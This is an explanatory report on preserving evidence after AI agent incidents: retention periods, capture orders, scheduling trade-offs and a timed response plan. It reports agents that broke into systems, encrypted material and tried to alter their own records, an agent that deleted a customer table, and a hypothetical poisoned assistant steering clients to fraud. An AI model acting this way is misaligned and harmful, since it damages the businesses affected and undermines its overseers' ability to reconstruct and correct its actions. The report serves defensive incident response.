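| Earlier versions of a memory that still exists | If the service keeps a history | If the service keeps a history | If the service keeps a history | If the service keeps a history |
| Earlier versions of a deleted memory | Usually, if the service keeps a history | For up to 48 hours on Google's Memory Bank | No | No |

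The web shop's staff noticed the deletion after 15 minutes, so they would be close to the first column. If a weekend had delayed them, as one seems to have delayed Hugging Face, they would be past the second column. The transcript would still exist, but the sandbox might be gone, along with the only copy of the agent's helper scripts.

Evidence on disk changes most at around a month, because several companies set a 30-day retention limit. Delays of 29 and 31 days can therefore leave very different evidence. After delays as long as those in the Medicare and Parse cases, an investigator would depend mostly on transcripts from a program that sets no age limit on them, histories of stored memories, and whatever the affected service had logged.

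That 30-day limit could have erased most of the activity recorded in the Hugging Face investigation's transcripts. They dated from 7 to 13 July. If OpenAI had deleted each one after 30 days, as Claude Code does by default, the first would have expired on 6 August and the last by 12 August. Wijk and colleagues received the nearly complete set on 15 August. Unless OpenAI had suspended the deletions or copied the transcripts earlier, the investigators would have had only their first set of about 285, and roughly 30% of the activity.

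### Why the published cases may mislead

An ordinary company probably can't expect to recover 90% of what its agents did. OpenAI both ran the agents and developed the models, so it could give investigators the models' full reasoning. An OpenAI customer would normally have only summaries and encrypted blocks. OpenAI also had a strong reason to keep the transcripts, since the purpose of the test was to study them.

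Hundreds of agents posted their findings, backups of their notes and working files to a shared board, so a fact missing from one transcript often survived in another agent's messages. This much copying is unusual, and an agent working alone in one sandbox may leave only one copy.

Reading the evidence also took resources that few victims have. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if they had averaged only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read all 1,300. Wijk and colleagues used AI analysis agents instead, and estimate that this took about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. A smaller company that can't pay for such analysis may get little more use from its transcripts than if they had expired. The agents also made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out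 of a draft figure. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and Wijk and colleagues aren't confident that they would have caught it lying.

Publication skews the sample. A detailed reconstruction appears only when somebody notices an incident, enough evidence survives to reconstruct it, and the companies involved agree to talk. Incidents that left no trace can't be counted, and a company with an embarrassing gap in its records has less reason to invite outside investigators. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the findings, and Wijk and colleagues say they were conscious of the need to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. They stand by their conclusions and report no important redactions beyond those they mention.

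This case may make the loss of evidence look worse than it usually is, because these agents were breaking into systems, encrypting some of their material and trying to alter their own records. An agent that deletes a table by mistake normally does nothing to hide it. In accidents like that, the main threats to the evidence are clean-up timers and people who repair the damage before copying anything.

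## In what order should responders capture the evidence?

Responders should start with quick steps that make evidence last longer, such as freezing the agent and pausing its sandbox. They should then copy valuable items that are quick to copy or about to disappear. Two published orders for AI incidents instead rank evidence mainly by how soon it disappears. Both work well as checklists, but a responder who follows either strictly can lose evidence, because lifetimes vary widely within each category and some copies take a long time.

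### Two published orders

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence. AI Investigations ranks seven in *First Hours*.

| Place | Dehghantanha and Homayoun | AI Investigations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory, including the KV cache | The live session and its context window |
| 2 | The assembled context window | The memory of the agent's process |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | The agent's local files |
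| 4 | The host machine's memory | The model provider's records |
| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Records of the services the agent used |
| 6 | Vector stores | Posts, emails, code and other things the agent left in the world |
| 7 | Records of tool calls, and the agent's long-term memory | Written accounts from the operator and witnesses |
| 8 | Model weights | |
| 9 | Training data and the model's history | |

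The lists differ largely because they are written for different readers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write for professional investigators, including police, and some of their readers will work for the company that trained the model. AI Investigations is written for an operator who may be "a team of one, at 3am" with no background in machine learning. Its list leaves out weights and training data, which that operator could rarely obtain, and adds witnesses and public posts.

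Nobody has validated either order on a body of real cases. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". AI Investigations drew its lessons from three public incidents and asks readers to report what worked and what didn't.

*First Hours* also departs from its own principle by putting witnesses last. AI Investigations says human memory lasts for days, but it ranks witnesses behind provider logs that may last 30 days and posts that may stay online forever. This does little harm, because witnesses can write their accounts while somebody else copies files. AI Investigations wants them to write separately, preferably before they read the agent's output. It also tells responders to change the order when something is disappearing faster than usual, such as an email trash folder that is about to empty.

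### Guidance from standards bodies and Microsoft

The US standards agency NIST takes a more flexible approach in *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Grance and colleagues, 2006). The guide advises analysts to weigh the likely value of the evidence, its volatility and the effort needed to collect it. For a running computer, it also suggests an order, starting with network connections, login sessions and the contents of memory. The three factors suit agents better than any fixed list does.

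The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project of the standards body OASIS, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. The framework lists interaction logs, configurations, model versions, network traffic and vector database queries as evidence, but doesn't rank them. It recommends making forensic copies before containment, but this advice appears below the containment measures, which for models with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. A responder who followed the page in order could therefore erase evidence before reading the advice to copy it.

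A rule to copy everything before containment is also too strict when an agent is still deleting tables. Responders should revoke the agent's access first, because this takes only a minute or two and leaves nearly all the evidence in place.

Microsoft (2026) published a playbook in June for investigating its Copilot and Azure AI services. Investigators first establish who used the AI system, when, and through which service, then determine what data it accessed, and finally assess any security alerts in that context. This is an order for analysing evidence, and it assumes that Microsoft's security products have already collected it. The records are mainly metadata about identities, times and resources, so they may show which file an agent opened but not the text that led it to do so.

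### Who can reach the evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by what the investigator can obtain. White-box access includes the model's weights and training data. Grey-box access covers a deployed agent's prompts, logs, memory stores and tool records, but not the model. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and their timing. The web shop has grey-box access, as do most companies that build on someone else's model.

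They illustrate the difference with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model provider can link the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm can show that a suspicious document in its database doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved harmfully but can't tell whether the model or its input was responsible, and the provider has since updated the model.

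From this they infer a "volatility reachability inversion". Responders can usually capture the most volatile evidence, such as the assembled context, only if somebody set up recording beforehand. The provider usually keeps the most durable evidence, such as weights and training data. The company that first suffers the harm may therefore have missed the volatile evidence and have no right to the durable evidence.

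This fits a poisoned model better than an ordinary accident. In the web shop case, the transcript and the notes file could explain why the agent mistook the customer table for a test copy, and the company has access to both. The model's weights would add little. Responders can also gain access to more evidence during an investigation, as Hugging Face did when it retrieved its attackers' logs from a third company's sandbox.

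Responders should send their request to the provider within the first half hour, even if the provider's records are supposed to last a month. The request takes a few minutes to send, but the provider then has to find the right person, check the customer's authority and suspend deletion. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that no standard procedure exists for this.

Responders should also ask the provider which exact model version answered the calls. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to offer "model version attestation", a verifiable record that ties an agent's behaviour to a particular model, configuration and set of retrieved documents. Until that exists, a customer has to rely on the version name in its own logs and on the provider's word.

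### Why a ranking of categories doesn't work

The lifetimes in current products overlap so much that no order of categories can be right for every agent.

| Category | A short lifetime | A long lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Less than one request | Up to 24 hours for OpenAI's cached keys and values |
| Sandbox files | 5 minutes on E2B's default timer | Kept after a stop on Daytona |
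| The agent's local files | 24 hours for OpenClaw's runtime logs | No age limit stated for Codex transcripts |
| The provider's records | Nothing after the response under some contracts | 30 days for Claude Fable 5 requests |
| History of a stored memory | 48 hours after deletion in Google's Memory Bank | 365 days for a memory that still exists |

AI Investigations puts all local files in one step and says they last until somebody cleans up. But that step includes OpenClaw logs that may disappear at the next restart, as well as transcripts that OpenClaw keeps indefinitely. A responder who follows the published order could still lose the logs by copying the large transcript folder first and restarting the agent before copying them.

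Sandbox files fit even less well, because none of the nine layers that Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe clearly covers them. These files may include the only copy of the agent's notes. AI Investigations includes the agent's workspace among the local files, which it ranks below process memory. But a rented sandbox may be gone within minutes, while the memory of a frozen process lasts as long as its machine stays on.

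A team can avoid the problem by using a separate order for each system, as Brezinski and Killalea advise, and by listing each item with its lifetime under the team's own settings.

### When "most volatile first" saves less evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to start with the most volatile evidence they can reach, "regardless of how probative the durable artifacts would be". That works if there is time to save everything. The example below uses invented numbers to show what can happen when there isn't.

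| Evidence | Time to copy | Disappears at | Strict order: finishes at | Skipping the image: finishes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory image | 12 minutes | Minute 13 | Minute 12, saved | Not attempted |
| Context export | 4 minutes | Minute 15 | Minute 16, lost | Minute 4, saved |
| Scratch files | 5 minutes | Minute 16 | Minute 21, lost | Minute 9, saved |

A lone responder who captures evidence strictly in order of lifetime, shortest first, saves only the memory image. Even if they went straight to the scratch files at minute 12, that copy would finish at minute 17, which is too late. A responder who skips the image saves the other two items, each with at least seven minutes to spare. Nobody working alone could save all three, because the copies take 21 minutes in total and the last item disappears at minute 16.

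Mathematicians have studied this problem as the scheduling of jobs on a single machine. *Basic Scheduling Algorithms for Single Machine Problems*, a teaching handout, describes the rule of always doing the job with the earliest deadline first. It proves that this rule minimises the maximum lateness, where

lateness = finishing time − deadline

In the strict order, the three jobs have a lateness of −1, 1 and 5 minutes. If the responder takes the export, then the files, then the image, the figures are −11, −7 and 8. The strict order has the lower maximum lateness, 5 minutes against 8, but it saves one item instead of two. Maximum lateness is a sensible target for deliveries that are still useful when late, but a copy that finishes one minute after the evidence has disappeared is no more useful than one that finishes an hour after.

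Moore (1968), in *An n Job, One Machine Sequencing Algorithm*, gave a method that minimises the number of late jobs instead. It is now usually called the Moore–Hodgson algorithm, and Cheriyan, Ravi and Skutella (2021), in *A simple proof of the Moore-Hodgson Algorithm*, offer a new proof that it works. For evidence, the steps are:

1. List the items in order of when they will disappear.
2. Add the next item to the plan and calculate when its copy would finish.
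3. If that would be too late, remove the item in the plan that takes longest to copy.
4. Continue until the list ends.

In the example, the responder first adds the memory image to the plan, and it fits. The context export would then finish at minute 16, one minute too late, so the responder removes the longest item, the image. The export now finishes at minute 4 and the scratch files at minute 9, both in time. One item has to be removed, and removing the longest frees the most time for everything that follows.

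The algorithm treats every item as equally valuable, but some evidence usually matters more. *Algorithms for Scheduling a Single Machine* covers the version in which each job has a weight. That version is much harder to solve when there are many jobs, but a responder has only a few, and can check which combinations fit and choose the most valuable one.

If the image is worth 10 points, the export 6 and the files 3, the strict order is right, because the image is worth more than the other two together. In the web shop, an image might be worth 10 points if the harness has overwritten the original conversation, but it is worth far less if the transcript still contains every message.

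The deadlines are also uncertain, and the image has only one minute to spare. If it has a 60% chance of finishing in time, its expected value falls from 10 points to 6. The other two items would still be worth nearly 9, because both have plenty of time. A responder who starts the image anyway should check its progress at minute 7, the last point at which abandoning it would leave time to copy both other items.

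If the evidence is on separate machines, a second responder removes the dilemma. One takes the image while the other takes the export and the files, and they have all three by minute 12. On any single machine, Brezinski and Killalea advised collecting evidence step by step. Two people copying from the same server compete for its disk, and each changes the memory the other may be trying to record.

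Changing the deadlines may work better still. Suppose a scheduled shutdown will erase the memory at minute 13, and the responder can spend one minute postponing the shutdown by half an hour. The export then finishes at minute 5, the files at minute 10 and the image at minute 22, so one person can save everything. Responders to an AI incident can often move deadlines that scheduling algorithms treat as fixed, by freezing a process, restarting an idle timer or switching off a clean-up script.

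### A timed sequence for the web shop

The sequence below assumes one trained responder, a harness the company controls, and a sandbox with a 20-minute idle timeout. The durations are illustrative. The last column lists what the company must have arranged before the accident.

| Start | Step | Why it comes here | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:35 | Write down the time and take a screenshot of the session | It takes seconds, and the screen may change | Nothing |
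| 14:36 | Save the database's list of open connections, then disable the agent's account and close its connections | The agent may delete more data, and the list disappears with the connections | A record of which account the agent uses |
| 14:38 | Freeze the harness | This prevents compaction and edits to the notes, and keeps the memory intact | Permission to suspend the process |
| 14:39 | Pause the sandbox, or restart its timer | The harness has stopped calling it, so the timer is running | The sandbox's ID and a tested command |
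| 14:40 | Copy the transcript, runtime logs and settings | They explain the most for two minutes' work, and a restart could delete the logs | **Automatic saving of transcripts** |
| 14:42 | Copy the sandbox's files | They include the only copy of the notes | Access to snapshots |
| 14:45 | Copy the harness's memory | The freeze has made this less urgent | A suitable tool, such as `gcore` |
| 14:47 | Ask the model provider to preserve its records | The provider needs time to act | **A contract under which the provider keeps requests** |
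| 14:52 | Export the memory store and its history | The frozen agent can't change it, but other agents might | **Automatic saving of revisions** |
| 15:05 | Export the database's logs and the identity service's records | These usually last for days or longer | **Automatic logging** |
| 15:20 | Collect the witnesses' written accounts | The witnesses have been writing them since 14:40 | Nothing |

If saving the list of connections would take more than a few seconds while the agent is deleting data, the responder should disable the account first, even if that means losing the list.

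Responders should copy the transcript before the sandbox, even though the transcript will probably last much longer, because this delays the sandbox copy by only two minutes. If the agent made its last call at 14:38, the sandbox copy would finish at 14:45, before an unpaused sandbox would expire at 14:58. With a five-minute timeout and no way to pause or extend it, the sandbox files would disappear at 14:43, so the responder should start copying them at 14:39 and copy the transcript afterwards.

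The provider's records come eighth because a delay of 12 minutes barely matters if they last 30 days. If the contract keeps them for only an hour, responders should send the request as soon as they freeze the agent, even though the provider may not act in time. If the provider keeps nothing, responders can skip this step, but they should check the contract in advance because providers sometimes still keep flagged requests.

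A second person would help most by handling the sandbox and the provider while the first works on the company's own server. AI Investigations also tells responders to calculate a checksum for each file and log each action with its UTC time. A colleague who knows nothing about AI can keep that log.

The shop can't trade without its customer table, so the staff won't want to wait until after 15:05 to restore it. They can restore the backup to a new database instead of overwriting the damaged one, which keeps the old files and logs. If there is no room for a second database, responders should copy the logs earlier, at 14:40. Nobody should restart the agent, update it or ask it questions until the copies are complete.

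### What must be automatic

Some of the most useful evidence was gone by 14:35, no matter how quickly the responder worked. The company has that evidence only if software recorded it automatically.

| Evidence | Why a responder is too late | What has to be running |
|---|---|---|
| The exact request sent at 14:20 | The harness assembles a new one for each call | A log of every request, with its settings |
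| Messages removed by compaction | The harness may have overwritten them | A log outside the harness that only accepts additions |
| Results of memory searches | Later searches may return something else | A record of the entries returned and their scores |
| Traffic to outside services | It lasts only as long as the transfer | A proxy that can decrypt it |
| People's edits to the agent's instructions | The transcript doesn't include them | Version control for those files |
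| A sandbox that expires before the alert | The vendor has destroyed it | A snapshot whenever a sandbox ends |

The table omits the provider's additions to the final prompt and the contents of accelerator memory because no customer can turn on recording for them. Losing the contents of accelerator memory matters little, since the provider can recompute the KV cache from the text.

The request log should take priority because it records what the model received just before the deletion and makes later compaction much less damaging. Its main drawback is reduced privacy. In a post on AI incident response, Microsoft warns that minimal logging and short retention protect users but leave investigators with less to examine, and it advises companies to resolve this conflict before an incident. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly recommends deciding during system design what to retain.

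Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect this to increase the logs available to investigators. The requirement won't help with every item in the table, because a system could log its events without keeping the full text of each request.

Responders can also automate much of the sequence. Brezinski and Killalea recommended automation for speed and accuracy, and said procedures should leave as few decisions as possible to be made during an incident. For the web shop, a single script could disable the account, freeze the harness, pause the sandbox and copy the transcript. That would cut six minutes of work to well under one minute. The team should rehearse the script on a test agent, because it would destroy evidence if it killed the process instead of suspending it.

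### How the sequence changes for other cases

In the web shop, the company controls the harness but rents the model and the sandbox. The capture order changes if the company controls everything, a vendor runs everything, or the agent belongs to someone else.

| | Self-hosted agent and model | Fully hosted agent | Outside victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revoke access and freeze the whole machine | Disable the agent through the vendor's controls, without deleting it | Block the attacker and copy the access logs |
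| 2 | Save the machine's memory | Export the conversation and the agent's settings | Copy the affected machines and anything the agent left on them |
| 3 | Copy the disk, including the model file | Ask the vendor to preserve everything else | Ask the agent's operator and model provider to preserve their records |
| 4 | Export records from outside services | Export the company's own identity and database logs | Save public traces, such as posts and links |

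**A self-hosted agent** leaves its evidence in one place, so responders can capture memory much earlier. Some local programs never write prompts to disk, as Murtuza found with llama.cpp's interactive mode, so shutting down the machine first would lose them. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, one snapshot can save the harness, its tools and its files from the same moment. The team should test this first, because many virtual machines with direct access to a graphics chip can't include memory in a snapshot.

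The model file isn't volatile, but somebody may replace it during the repair. A copy of the file and its random sampling settings would let investigators rerun the agent under almost the same conditions. Few web shops that run an agent on a rented model could do this. Even a company that downloads its model rarely receives the training data, so investigators' access would still be incomplete.

With **a fully hosted agent**, the company has no process to freeze or memory to copy, so the request to the vendor moves from eighth place to third, after only the steps the company can finish in a few minutes. Exporting the settings early protects against gaps in the vendor's logs. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log some administrative actions, including changes to an agent's sharing, authentication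 and logging, between at least 29 August and 25 September 2025.

Microsoft fixed the problem by 5 October after Datadog Security Labs reported it. But in March 2026, two of the four affected event types were again not being logged consistently. In an incident, someone could have changed who was allowed to use an agent without leaving a record in the expected log. The current settings would still show the result of the change. A company can check for such gaps beforehand by making a harmless change to a test agent and seeing whether it appears in the log.

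**An outside victim** has no access to the agent and may not know that one was involved. Responders should capture the victim's own logs first because nobody else will preserve them. Next, they should copy any machines the attacker used before rebuilding them, since those machines may contain the attacker's tools, credentials or working notes, as the sandbox in the Hugging Face case did.

Responders can't wait for the full analysis before sending the request to the agent's operator. The operator may not know that anything happened, so its scheduled deletions will continue. If it keeps transcripts for 30 days and the victim asks on day 2, it has up to 28 days to find and save them. In the Parse case, a request would have come far too late to save transcripts kept for only 30 days.

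In a checklist for security teams, SANS asks whether a company's plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call and what to request. A useful request would cover the network addresses and credentials involved, the accounts affected and the times in UTC. It should also cover every transcript from the period that mentions the victim's systems, not just those that show a successful break-in. OpenAI's first, narrower search in the Hugging Face case missed most of the agents' activity.
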